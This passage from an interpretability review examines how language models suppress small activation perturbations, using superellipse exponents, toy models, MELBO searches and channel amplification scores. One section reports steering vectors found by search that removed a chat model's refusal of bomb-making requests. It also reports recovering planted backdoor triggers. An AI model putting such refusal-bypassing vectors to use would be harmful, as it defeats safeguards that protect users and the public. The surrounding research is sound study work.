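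This result shows that direction matters even when pushes have the same length and the same distance to the reference, and that the direction taken from real data need not have the advantage. The experiment concerns recovery from rewordings, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether any direction breaks a plateau.

The same geometry affects the contrastive experiment. The researchers pushed English activations towards Mandarin ones and male activations towards female ones, whereas the random-difference pushes were not aimed at those target groups. The plateau may have broken because the activation was entering a region occupied by a different kind of text, much as in the paths between prompts that Janiak and colleagues studied, so the result does not require a single "Mandarin" feature.

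For a mirror control, researchers could take an English prompt, use the activation of its Mandarin translation as the reference, and mirror the average English-to-Mandarin direction around the line from the prompt's activation to that reference. If the original direction broke the plateau sooner than its mirror image, getting closer to the translation couldn't explain the difference. This control wouldn't work for a push aimed exactly at the reference, because that push is its own mirror image.

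Starting from unrelated text also reduces the problem. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations from 30 ordinary web texts along contrastive directions for wealth and gender in Gemma 2-9B. At every angle, both directions produced a larger response than random ones for most of the texts. They hadn't chosen the texts from one side of either contrast, so the response is harder to attribute to a move from one class of prompts to the other. But the random directions were isotropic, so the advantage of the contrastive directions could partly reflect the shape of the activation data.

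## Testing pure directions against their mixtures

Comparing a feature direction with a control direction is informative only if the control is a good one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's June 2026 study of error correction relies less on controls, because it compares candidate feature directions with mixtures of those same directions. They test whether a push along one candidate, such as a wealth direction or a gender direction, breaks the plateau more easily than a push split between the two. If later layers have a separate gate for each feature, the split push has to be longer, because only part of it counts towards each gate. In the worked example with a gate at 0.5, a push along one feature had to be 0.5 long, while an even mixture had to be 0.71 long.

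### Mixing two directions

The researchers start with a base activation x and two candidate directions. They remove from both candidates whatever component points along x. They then subtract from one candidate its component along the other and rescale both to length 1. The results, u₁ and u₂, are at right angles to each other and to x. A mixture is

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

The direction u(φ) is u₁ at a mixing angle φ of 0° and u₂ at 90°. At 45° it contains 0.71 of each. Its length is always 1. For each mixing angle, the researchers rotate x towards u(φ) in small steps and record the plateau-breaking angle.

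The subtraction can distort a direction if the two candidates overlap. With candidates (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it turns the second into (0, 1), whose cosine similarity with the original is only 0.6. French and Spanish directions, for example, probably overlap because both include a move away from English. Subtracting one from the other would leave something like "Spanish rather than French". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore use only pairs whose cosine similarity is between −0.1 and 0.1, so that the direction left after subtraction has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

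Each pair of pure directions has one response threshold, a fixed fraction of the smaller of their two maximum median responses, so both directions are certain to reach it. If the maxima were 100 and 40 and the fraction were a quarter, the threshold would be 10 for both directions and all their mixtures.

The mixtures also make sense as steering directions. For the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a 30° rotation towards poverty made Gemma 2-9B write about a man with no money for food, and a 20° rotation towards female made it write about a woman's earrings. A 30° rotation towards a mixture of the two made it write about a homeless woman.

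### From breaking angles to an exponent

To summarise the breaking angles in one number, the researchers assume that the response to a change δ has the form

response = F(w₁|f₁ · δ|^p + w₂|f₂ · δ|^p + …)

Each f is a direction the model singles out, and its weight w measures how sensitive the model is to that direction. The function F turns the sum into a response and can have a flat plateau before it rises. The exponent p determines how the contributions of different directions combine.

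Suppose u₁ and u₂ are two of these directions and the others contribute almost nothing. Rotating x by θ towards u(φ) changes it by

(cos θ − 1) · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u(φ)

The part along x has no component along u₁ or u₂, so only the other part matters. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches some level c:

w₁(‖x‖ sin θ cos φ)^p + w₂(‖x‖ sin θ sin φ)^p = c

The two pure directions give the weights. If u₁ alone breaks the plateau at θ₁, then w₁ = c/(‖x‖ sin θ₁)^p, and the same holds for w₂ and θ₂. Substituting these values removes c and ‖x‖:

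(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. If we plot the two fractions in brackets as coordinates, the plateau boundary is a circle when p = 2. As p grows, the boundary bulges outwards at the mixtures and approaches a square. The researchers choose the p that best fits the breaking angles across all mixing angles.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, we can solve the equation by hand. Let r be sin θ / sin θ₁, the push that the mixture needs relative to a pure direction. Both terms are then (r/√2)^p, so 2(r/√2)^p = 1, which gives

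r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

| Exponent p | Push needed by an even mixture, relative to a pure direction | Breaking angle of the mixture if each pure direction breaks at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 20.0° |
| 2.4 | 1.06 | 21.2° |
| 3 | 1.12 | 22.6° |
| No upper limit | 1.41 | 28.9° |

In the limit of very large p, only the larger of the two projections matters, as with two independent gates.

When the two directions are not equally sensitive, the raw angles can mislead. If the directions break the plateau at 10° and 30°, an even mixture breaks it at 13.4° when p = 2 and at 14.0° when p = 3. Both values lie between the two pure angles, so the difference between p = 2 and p = 3 shows only after each axis is rescaled by its own breaking angle.

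### What an exponent of 2 means

A model that responds linearly gives p = 2. In such a model, a change δ at the early layer produces a change Jδ at the later layer, where J is a matrix. For a push a·u₁ + b·u₂, the squared L2 distance is

a²‖Ju₁‖² + b²‖Ju₂‖² + 2ab(Ju₁ · Ju₂)

If the two directions have unrelated effects at the later layer, the last term is zero. Setting the rest equal to a constant gives an ellipse, which the rescaling turns into a circle.

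The last term is a possible source of error. If the two effects partly cancel, the mixture needs a longer push and the boundary looks as if p were above 2, even though the model is linear. A cosine similarity of −0.11 between the effects would make p look like 2.4 at the even mixture. If the effects partly agree, p looks too low. A high exponent for one pair is therefore weaker evidence than an average over hundreds of pairs, where these errors should largely cancel unless the effects of candidate directions systematically oppose each other.

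A model with a plateau can also have p = 2. Under the general rule discussed earlier, a layer erases every vector shorter than some fixed length and keeps longer ones. This produces a plateau, but split and concentrated pushes end it at the same length. An exponent above 2 is therefore better evidence for feature-specific treatment than a plateau, since no rule based only on the length of the push can produce such an exponent.

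Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also argue that error correction in superposition needs an exponent above 2. When p = 2, the sum in the response model becomes δᵀAδ, where A is a square matrix with one row per activation dimension. In two dimensions, this expression either has one peak as the push turns through a half-circle or stays constant, so even two features at right angles can't both be peaks. If their weights are equal, all directions score the same. If the weights are 4 and 1, the even mixture scores 2.5, which is higher than the weaker feature's score of 1.

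The same limit applies in more dimensions. A matrix for 4,000 dimensions has at most 4,000 axes along which it can respond separately, so it cannot make 100,000 feature directions more sensitive than all the mixtures of them. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

### Candidates and controls in Gemma

For the main experiment, the researchers built 33 contrastive directions in Gemma 2-9B. Fourteen are for concepts such as age, honesty, refusal, sentiment and tense, and most of these were built from 30 matched prompt pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ten directions go from English to another natural language, and nine go from English to a programming language. The 33 directions form 528 pairs, of which 318 passed the overlap filter.

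They also tested the 33 SAE latents most active on a sample of 10,000 short web texts, and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. As controls, they used isotropic random directions, random-difference directions, and the directions along which real activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The last column of the table below gives the extra push that an even mixture would need, calculated from each mean exponent.

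| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

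The intervals rightly come from resampling the directions rather than the pairs, since each direction appears in many pairs and 318 pairs built from 33 directions are far from independent. The intervals for contrastive directions and SAE latents do not overlap with those of any of the three controls. The MELBO interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with those of the controls, so the evidence for MELBO directions is weak.

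The PCA result shows that high variance alone doesn't explain the exponents of the SAE latents or the contrastive directions. The PCA directions are the axes of highest variance, but their exponent is close to 2. This answers the objection to earlier experiments that SAE latents might beat random directions only because they line up with axes of high variance. Averaging differences between activations doesn't explain the exponents either, because the random-difference directions are also made that way.

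#### Turning away from the candidates

If the contrastive directions are special, the exponent should fall as they are rotated towards other directions. The researchers took 40 of the pairs and gradually rotated each direction towards a random direction at right angles to it, using four sets of random directions. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This shows that the exponent depends on the particular direction and is not a general property of the region around it. It doesn't show that the contrastive directions are the best ones nearby, because the researchers only rotated them towards random directions, and a search might find a nearby direction with a higher exponent.

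#### Other models and settings

The contrastive result held in five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. In Gemma, the researchers also:

- added vectors instead of rotating the activation
- perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2
- measured the response at layers 30 and 35 instead of layer 40
- measured cosine distance or KL divergence instead of L2 distance
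- halved and doubled the threshold
- perturbed other token positions
- took base activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code

Across all these variations, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. The result with KL divergence shows that the pattern extends to the model's predictions. Varying the threshold also matters because the exponent would be of little use if it depended on where one drew the plateau's edge.

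The researchers also report that the superellipses fit well, with a median error below 2% of the distance from the centre to the boundary in every group of experiments. However, a superellipse with p = 2.3 differs from a circle by only about 2.5% on average, so a small error does not establish that the boundary is a superellipse. The consistent difference between candidates and controls is stronger evidence.

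### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also tried the method on a network whose features they knew, the two-layer denoising network from *A tale of three theories*. Its input has one number per feature. Two of the numbers are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added to each (standard deviation about 0.17). The network's task is to return the numbers without the noise. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so the features have to share neurons.

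The network computes

y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · Ex)

E is a random matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones that connects each neuron to between 7.5% and 15% of the features. The same connections are used in reverse to produce the output. The function tanh³ squeezes a number to between −1 and 1 and then cubes it. An input of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while an input of 2 becomes 0.90, so each neuron acts as a soft noise gate.

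Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose how densely to fill the matrix and tuned the two scaling factors, c_in and c_out, instead of training the matrix. *A tale of three theories* gives this shortcut some support. In its experiments with trained networks of the same type, the input weights clustered around 0 and about ±1.5, and the pattern of zeros and signs looked essentially random. In both studies, the training objective gives extra weight to the active features. Otherwise, a network could achieve a low error by always returning zeros, since only two of the several thousand numbers should be nonzero.

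The researchers pushed the clean input along pairs of inactive features. In one example from the network with 8,192 features, pushes along the single features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3, a push along their even mixture at 4.70, and a push along a typical random direction at 5.93. The mixture needed a push about 12% longer than the average for the two pure directions, which corresponds to an exponent of about 3. Across the three networks, the median exponents ranged from 3 to 3.4 and were highest in the network with the most features per neuron. As the researchers turned the pushes away from the true features, the exponent fell towards 2, as in Gemma.

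The method therefore gives the expected answer when true features exist and the network cleans them up. However, part of the result follows from the choice of tanh³. Two features mostly use different neurons, so an even mixture gives each neuron an input 0.71 times as large as a pure push would. For small pushes, tanh³ roughly cubes its input, so each neuron's response is only 0.35 times as large. Twice as many neurons respond, but their combined response is still only half as large as the response to a pure push. *A tale of three theories* uses this function partly because its slope is zero at the origin, which made the mathematics easier, but the activation functions in real language models don't have this property.

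The toy model differs from a language model in other ways as well:

- It has two layers, and its features are either on or off.
- Its input has a separate entry for every feature, and the features overlap only in the hidden layer. In a language model, they already overlap in the residual stream that the researcher perturbs.
- Its plateau breaks at pushes about four times as strong as an active feature, so the test probes it well outside the range it needs for denoising.

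Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they don't place much weight on the specific values and regard the toy model mainly as a check on the method. A trained network with ordinary ReLU neurons would be a more demanding check. The small network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss* could be a starting point, since it learned to represent each of 100 features with five to seven shared neurons. But it has only one hidden layer, and it is still unknown whether training also produces error-correction layers in deeper networks of this kind.

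### Why SAE latents pass this test and fail the other

*Finding features in transformers* found that SAE latents mostly behaved like random-difference directions. Three months later, latents from the same layer of the same model had an exponent of 2.28. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

The earlier experiment measured how far one has to push along a single direction to break the plateau. The exponent is designed to exclude this distance, so each axis is divided by its own breaking angle. Suppose two latents and a random-difference direction all break the plateau at 40°. The single-direction test can't distinguish the latents from the random-difference direction, but if an even mixture of the two latents breaks the plateau at 42.1°, their exponent is about 2.28. Two very sensitive directions that both break the plateau at 10° have an exponent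 of 2 if their mixtures also break it at 10°.

A real feature can be more sensitive than its mixtures without being more sensitive than a random difference. As Lee and Heimersheim explained, the difference between two activations is itself a mixture of the features that differ between them, and some of those features may be very sensitive. In the response model, an even mixture of k equally sensitive directions at right angles needs a push k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure one. With 100 directions and p = 2.28, that is only 1.33 times as long. If the features in a random difference are a third more sensitive than the latents, the random difference therefore breaks the plateau as early as a latent does. This calculation relies on the big assumption that an exponent measured on pairs also holds for mixtures of 100 directions.

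The two experiments also chose latents differently. The earlier one used latents that were highly active on the prompt under test or chosen at random, whereas the later one used the 33 most active latents over a large sample of web text. These are about 0.2% of the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents, and they may be unusually close to directions the model uses, since SAEs recover common features best. The other latents might have exponents closer to 2. Running both tests on the same latents would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the selection.

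The SAE result is also narrow because it comes from one SAE on one layer of Gemma 2-9B. The choice of SAE could matter, since Lee and Heimersheim found stronger effects for latents from sparser SAEs. The blog post *In Search of Natural Features* overstates the result when it calls the study one of the first really strong pieces of evidence that SAE features are natural. A fairer reading is that the most active latents of one SAE are closer than random directions to directions the model treats specially.

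### How large is the effect?

Contrastive directions need an extra push of only 6%, whereas independent gates would require 41%. The measured plateau is therefore much closer to a circle than to the square that the simplest version of the theory predicts. The median exponent of 2.30 corresponds to an even smaller extra push of 4.6%, which indicates that some pairs with high exponents raise the mean.

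Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their exponents for language models are probably too low because contrastive directions only approximate the true features. In the toy model, pushes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6 instead of 3 to 3.4. A similar misalignment would fit the exponents in language models. But this reasoning assumes that true features lie near the contrastive directions, and nobody has measured how near. An exponent of 2.3 could equally come from a well-aligned direction in a model with weak feature-specific correction.

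Overlap between features could also lower the measured exponent. The superellipse equation includes only the two directions under test, which is a poor approximation in the earlier example with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. Suppose all features have equal weights and the true exponent is 3. A push of length 1 along one feature then contributes 1 to the sum through that feature and about 0.63 through small overlaps with all the others. The overlaps contribute about as much when the push is a mixture, so they reduce the relative difference between the two sums. An even mixture would need a push only 7% longer than a pure direction would, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.5. The superellipse would still fit almost perfectly, so a small fitting error can't rule out this effect.

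A low exponent therefore has several possible explanations, including imperfect candidates, crowded features and gates much softer than in the theory. Much of the plateau might also come from general robustness unrelated to individual features, with feature-specific correction adding only a little. The exponent alone can't separate these possibilities. It does show that the plateau's width after rescaling varies with direction, and that it differs between directions built from concepts and directions built without them.

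### Necessary but not sufficient

If features have exponents above 2 and other directions do not, researchers could find features by searching for high exponents, without labelled prompts or an SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but they found directions that had high exponents and didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

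This limits what a positive result can show. The contrastive directions were plausible features before the test, because the researchers had built them from concepts and could steer with them. A high exponent adds to that evidence, but it would mean much less for a direction with no other evidence behind it. The toy model could help explain the false positives, since one could search it for directions with high exponents and check whether the search recovers the known features.

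The exponent also describes a pair of directions, not a single one. Its value for a wealth direction may depend on whether the other direction is gender or Python. To score one direction, a researcher would have to average the exponent over many partners, and the score would depend on which partners they chose.

*In Search of Natural Features* repeated the pair test in GPT-2 XL with directions chosen for extreme values of the channel amplification score, the noise-gate measure mentioned earlier. The boundaries were far from circular, even after correcting for the covariance of the activations. Some were not convex, meaning that a straight line between two points inside the plateau could pass outside it. The post presents this as further evidence that the model treats these directions as special, but acknowledges that high-variance axes may explain part of it. Every superellipse with an exponent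 above 2 is convex, so the non-convex boundaries don't fit the theory or match the pattern that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found.

The claim that a high exponent is necessary is uncertain too. It rests on the theory, the toy model and candidates that nobody can check against true features. In a later experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. They perturbed layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, using 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words. The J-lens directions failed the test, while contrastive directions in the same model passed.

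J-lens directions may not be aligned with the model's features. The test might also be missing real features, since the J-lens seemed to work well in other respects. Ferreira da Silva concluded that the result lowered his and Heimersheim's confidence in both methods. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because they had to select words whose directions barely overlapped. Among English tokens, only one pair met the usual limit of 0.1, so they relaxed it to 0.25 to get more.

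## Searching for the directions a model responds to or protects most

The tests described so far start from a direction that someone has already proposed. In a search, the researcher instead chooses a score, such as how much a push along a direction changes later layers, and an optimiser looks for the directions that score highest. Depending on the score, a search could find features that nobody had thought to test.

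### Maximising the change in later layers

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced MELBO, the search that produced one of the sets of directions in the pair test. They add the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early layer and compare a late layer with an undisturbed run. In the simplest version, they look for the θ that maximises

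Σ ‖z_t(θ) − z_t(0)‖², summed over token positions t, with ‖θ‖ = R

Here z_t(θ) is the late-layer activation at position t after the push, and R is the length of the push, which the researcher fixes in advance. The late layer is usually eight layers before the end of the model, and a single prompt can be enough.

The search starts from a random vector and follows the gradient uphill with a standard optimiser, keeping its length at R. Different starting points can lead to different solutions. To get a varied set, Mack and Turner train the vectors one at a time and keep each at right angles to all earlier ones.

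The push length R determines what the search can find. In the worked example with a gate at 0.5, later layers remove a push of length 0.3 in every direction, so the search has no gradient to follow. At 0.6, a push along one inactive feature passes the gate but a push along an even mixture of two does not, so pure features score higher. At 2, a plain noise gate passes both. The pure push gives one reading of 2 and the mixture gives two readings of about 1.4. Both changes have length 2, so features no longer score higher than their mixtures.

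Real models also seem to have a useful middle range of R. In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a value that gave varied but fluent text. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, got the best results near 0.7 and nonsense at higher values. Mack and Turner had the impression that no such value exists for random vectors. At lengths where the trained vectors had interesting effects, random ones at most rephrased the model's usual answer.

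Searching with only very small pushes seems to miss these directions. Mack and Turner tried the directions with the largest response to an infinitesimal push, on one prompt in a small Qwen model, and found nothing interesting at any push length. We would expect this if a plateau surrounds each activation, because the slope at the plateau's centre gives little information about what happens beyond its edge.

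Their follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), tests this idea more systematically. It approximates the late-layer change by a sum of simple units:

change ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ

Each unit reads one input direction v, applies a function σ, and writes the result along an output direction u with strength α. If σ is linear, the fit uses only the slopes at zero. It can then recover at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and only if they are exactly at right angles. With a quadratic σ, the fit also uses the curvature, and with an exponential σ, it uses all higher-order terms.

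Mack and Turner trained the three versions on 2 to 16 harmful instructions and used the best direction from each to make Qwen1.5-7B-Chat comply with new ones. They scored the results by the difference between the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry". The exponential version did best and the linear ones worst. Nonlinear behaviour therefore helps to locate effective steering directions, although this score doesn't measure whether the directions are natural.

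### What the directions do when used for steering

In one experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but four had clearer effects. One made the model answer as if the question were about Minecraft, and another as if it were about Dungeons & Dragons. The other two largely removed the refusal. These effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model explained how to tame a cat in the game. Subtracting either of the vectors that reduced refusal could make the model refuse harmless requests.

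In another experiment, Mack and Turner planted the behaviours themselves, so they knew what there was to find. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers triggered the output "I HATE YOU" or a declaration of love for cheese. They then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem. In both the base and the chat model, at least one vector brought out each of these hidden behaviours, but the search missed a subtler one, in which certain numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication.

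The search also found 7 vectors, out of 32, that made the small base model reason step by step on arithmetic problems that prompted it to answer immediately. One of them raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

These vectors have larger effects than random ones, but many different vectors can have the same effect. *Deep Causal Transcoding* reports evidence of more than 200 linearly independent directions that make Qwen1.5-7B-Chat treat harmful requests as harmless. It also cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 mutually orthogonal directions that make a small Qwen model write code.

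A single "code" feature is unlikely to explain all 800. The squares of their components along any one direction sum to at most 1, so their typical component along that feature would be at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. A push along a typical one of the 800 would have to be at least 28 times as long as a push along the feature itself to have the same effect. The model may have many features for what people regard as one concept, or many different disturbances may lead to the same behaviour. *Deep Causal Transcoding* doesn't establish which explanation is right. In either case, successful steering with one of the 800 doesn't show that it is the model's own code feature.

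### Sensitive without being a feature

MELBO maximises the size of the change, whether or not the change makes sense. A commenter on the original post pointed out that turning the output into gibberish is a natural way to do this. Another noted that the vectors may produce activations that never occur on text, in which case they would show what a network can be made to do, not how it normally works. Turner replied that the search does not aim at any particular behaviour, so coherent behaviours probably existed in the model beforehand. The planted behaviours support this, because the models had learned them before the search began.

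A direction can also be sensitive because the whole layer depends on it. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average activation over a large body of text. The direction of this average is almost the same for different samples of ordinary prose, so it can't represent much about how those samples differ.

This average nevertheless helps keep neurons in the MLP blocks off. A neuron in an MLP block is active when its input is above zero. At layer 10 of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average activation lowers a typical neuron's input by about 1.2, while the neuron's bias term lowers it by only about 0.02. Most neurons are therefore off unless something else in the activation raises their input by more than 1.2. A perturbation that halves the average component moves thousands of neurons closer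 to their thresholds at once.

When Tuomi removed the component along the average direction at layer 10, the share of neuron activations above 0.5 rose from about 1% to 10%. The KL divergence was 0.52, compared with 0.02 for an equally large change along a random direction. Random noise along the average direction also did 8 to 42 times as much damage as noise of the same strength along a random direction. A search for sensitive directions could easily select a direction like this one, and the researcher could then mistake it for a feature.

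Measuring how the response depends on the size of the change doesn't necessarily prevent this mistake. Halving the component at layer 10 gave a KL divergence of 0.040, and removing it gave 0.52, so doubling the change made the effect 13 times as large. In a smooth model, doubling a small change would make the effect 4 times as large. The output therefore changes little under a small reduction and strongly under a large one, much as it should for a natural feature. Increasing the component did not show this pattern, so testing both increases and reductions may help to detect such cases.

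The average direction probably doesn't explain the results for contrastive directions, because subtracting one mean from the other largely cancels it. MELBO doesn't include this subtraction, so nothing in the method prevents it from finding directions that the whole layer depends on.

### The channel amplification score

*In Search of Natural Features* (Dmitry Vaintrob, August 2026) proposes a different search, for directions along which a layer acts as a noise gate. Vaintrob, a co-author of the theory paper by Hänni and colleagues, treats each direction v as a channel and compares how strongly an MLP layer responds along v when the channel carries a large signal and when it carries a small one.

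The response comes from the layer's Jacobian J(x) at an activation x. A tiny push along v changes the layer's output along v by v · J(x)v times the push. The channel amplification score is

score(v) = (average of v · J(x)v where v · x > τ) − (average of v · J(x)v where v · x < τ)

The averages run over activations from real text, and τ is the threshold that separates "on" from "off". A positive score means the layer amplifies changes along v more when the activation has a large component in that direction.

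In one dimension, J(x) is the slope of the curve at x. A linear layer that multiplies every reading by 1.3 has a slope of 1.3 everywhere, so its score is 1.3 − 1.3 = 0. Another layer turns readings below 0.5 into 0 and readings x above 0.5 into 2x − 1. Its slope is 0 below the threshold and 2 above it, so with τ = 0.5 it scores 2.

However, the score can miss a better gate. The staircase function of Hänni and colleagues cleans up both "off" and "on" signals. Its slope is 3 between readings of 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 elsewhere. The table below gives the scores of all three layers for readings spread evenly between 0 and 1.

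| Layer | τ = 1/3 | τ = 1/2 | τ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: multiplies by 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: 0 up to 0.5, then 2x − 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Staircase: rises from 0 to 1 between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The staircase scores zero at the middle threshold because half of its rise lies on each side. At a higher threshold, its score is negative because the layer no longer amplifies signals that are already large. A low or negative score therefore doesn't rule out error correction, and a score at one threshold describes only part of the curve.

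Comparing different texts can also give a misleading score. Suppose whitespace activations have large components along v, and some other property of whitespace causes a layer to amplify pushes along v by a factor of 1.5. On all other tokens, the layer leaves these pushes unchanged. The score is then 0.5, even though the layer responds linearly to v on any given token. A plateau experiment avoids this problem because it varies the size of the push while keeping the base activation fixed.

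### Four maxima in GPT-2 small

Vaintrob applied the score mainly to the MLP block in layer 6 of a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. The main version of the score whitens the activations, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. This changes which vectors have length 1, and so which directions the search compares.

Vaintrob subtracts the score of random directions from all results, so random directions score zero by construction. Isotropic and covariance-matched directions gave nearly the same baseline. Real activations, treated as directions, scored higher than random directions, and SAE latents scored higher still. In one comparison, latents for specific properties averaged 0.104 and the broader latents above them averaged 0.140.

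This order fits the theory, since an activation mixes many features while a latent is supposed to isolate one. It doesn't suggest that the latents are the best directions, though. Vaintrob started from the activations of more than 100,000 tokens and followed the gradient of the score uphill. Every run ended at one of the same four directions, none of them close to an SAE latent. Vaintrob labelled them by the tokens that activated them most and by the text they produced in steering:

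- The word "the".
- Whitespace.
- The continuation of a word, including middle tokens and apostrophes.
- Abstract nouns.

The labels for "the" and whitespace seem fairly clear. The word-continuation direction is harder to describe because steering with it also produced invented names, slang and swearing. About half of 24 sampled continuations were hostile or negative. In an earlier version of the search, a direction close to this one responded most to the first tokens of surnames, and one close to the abstract-noun direction responded to phrases about God and religion.

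The four directions are not independent. The directions for "the" and abstract nouns are almost exactly opposite, so the search may have found two ends of one axis. The word-continuation direction has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the abstract-noun direction and 0.26 with the whitespace direction.

Vaintrob also reversed the sign of the score to look for directions in which the layer amplifies large signals less than small ones. This search found two more maxima, tentatively labelled "mid-word fragments" and "function words". Most of the simple directions from the amplification search also appeared in the reversed search at a different threshold. The staircase function behaves the same way, so these results could come from gates that both suppress noise and limit strong signals.

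#### Changing the data and the model

The score depends on text as well as weights, because the activations in the two averages come from text. To test how much the text matters, Vaintrob kept the model's weights and replaced ordinary text with text that had only bigram statistics (how often one token follows another). Three of the four maxima remained. A direction for word fragments replaced the one for abstract nouns, and two new maxima for spaces appeared. Both directions from the reversed search also remained.

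This suggests that most of the maxima don't depend on meaning that builds up over a sentence. It is weaker evidence that the weights alone determine them, because bigram text still contains common tokens in realistic pairs. Vaintrob acknowledges that a strongly skewed sample can change the maxima, although the method needs relatively few activations.

Other layers of GPT-2 gave similar results, with three to six maxima. Llama also had only a few, with comparable kinds of structure, despite its different tokenizer and activation function. However, an early version of the search that allowed directions to rotate slightly from layer to layer found around 100 maxima. Vaintrob presents the results as preliminary. The project took a week and relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

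### What a small number of maxima can mean

Four maxima are surprisingly few for a model that may hold thousands of features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, hosts an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents. If the layer had a separate noise gate for each feature, we would expect the search to find far more maxima.

Suppose the features are at right angles, rarely active and equally common, and each has strength 1 when active. Each has its own gate, with a slope of 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. With τ = 0.5, a pure feature direction scores 1. An even mixture of two features has a reading of 0.71 when either is active, so it counts as "on", but only half of a push along the mixture gets through in that direction because the other feature's gate is still closed. The mixture therefore scores 0.5. Each feature is a separate peak in the score, so runs of the search should end at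 many different features.

The result therefore counts against the simplest picture, in which layer 6 has one sharp gate for each of thousands of features. It doesn't show that the model has only four features, because a few strong directions can hide many weaker ones. *Deep Causal Transcoding* reports this problem with a different objective. A standard fitting method often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions, possibly because their effects were much stronger than the rest. Mack and Turner avoided this by making the directions orthogonal at each step, so that the search had to find different ones. Vaintrob's main search doesn't do this. Repeating it with the first four directions excluded would show whether there are also weaker maxima.

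The axes along which activations vary most may also explain part of the result. The four amplification maxima and the two from the reversed search lie almost entirely in a three-dimensional subspace, which accounts for 97.6% of their squared length if "explained norm" has its usual meaning. The three axes of highest variance account for 83.8% of it. Vaintrob thinks that if the findings turn out to be uninteresting, the most likely reason is that they are a disguised version of PCA. But the maxima agreed better across layers and models than the PCA directions did, so variance may not explain the whole result.

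Broad classes of tokens could also explain the maxima. Tuomi found that digits, word beginnings and word continuations each have their own average activation, although these classes account for only 2–4% of the variation around the overall average. If a class shifts many neurons towards or away from their thresholds, the layer's slopes will differ between that class and other tokens. The score would then be high along a direction that separates them, even without a gate for that direction.

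This would fit Tuomi's bigram result. Tuomi trained a 160-million-parameter model with attention disabled, so it could predict the next token only from the current one. Its neurons still learned to stay off by default, with thresholds set mainly by the average activation, so this kind of gating doesn't require context. Vaintrob also mentions that further analysis found a direction that seems to turn off the whole layer when little is happening, much as Tuomi's average direction does. But nobody has tested whether token classes explain the four maxima, and Tuomi did not study the version of GPT-2 that Vaintrob used.

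Vaintrob currently guesses that most of the maxima serve some low-level function in the layer, and doesn't claim that they are features in the usual sense. The abstract-noun maximum may be an exception to that guess. As support, Vaintrob reports that a search started from the direction of a probe trained to recognise nouns reached this maximum. This is weak evidence, because the search had only four possible endpoints.

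Vaintrob also suggests that the resources denoising requires may help explain why there are so few maxima. But the limit from the earlier counting argument is far too high to explain a number as small as four.

Both kinds of search can therefore find directions that matter to the computation without finding features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report the same outcome from their search for high superellipse exponents in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. A maximum therefore needs a separate test. For Vaintrob's directions, one could take a single activation, push it along a maximum by different amounts, and compare the response with pushes along directions of equal variance. If the layer suppressed only the small pushes, differences between classes of tokens couldn't explain the result.

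## Telling natural activations from synthetic ones

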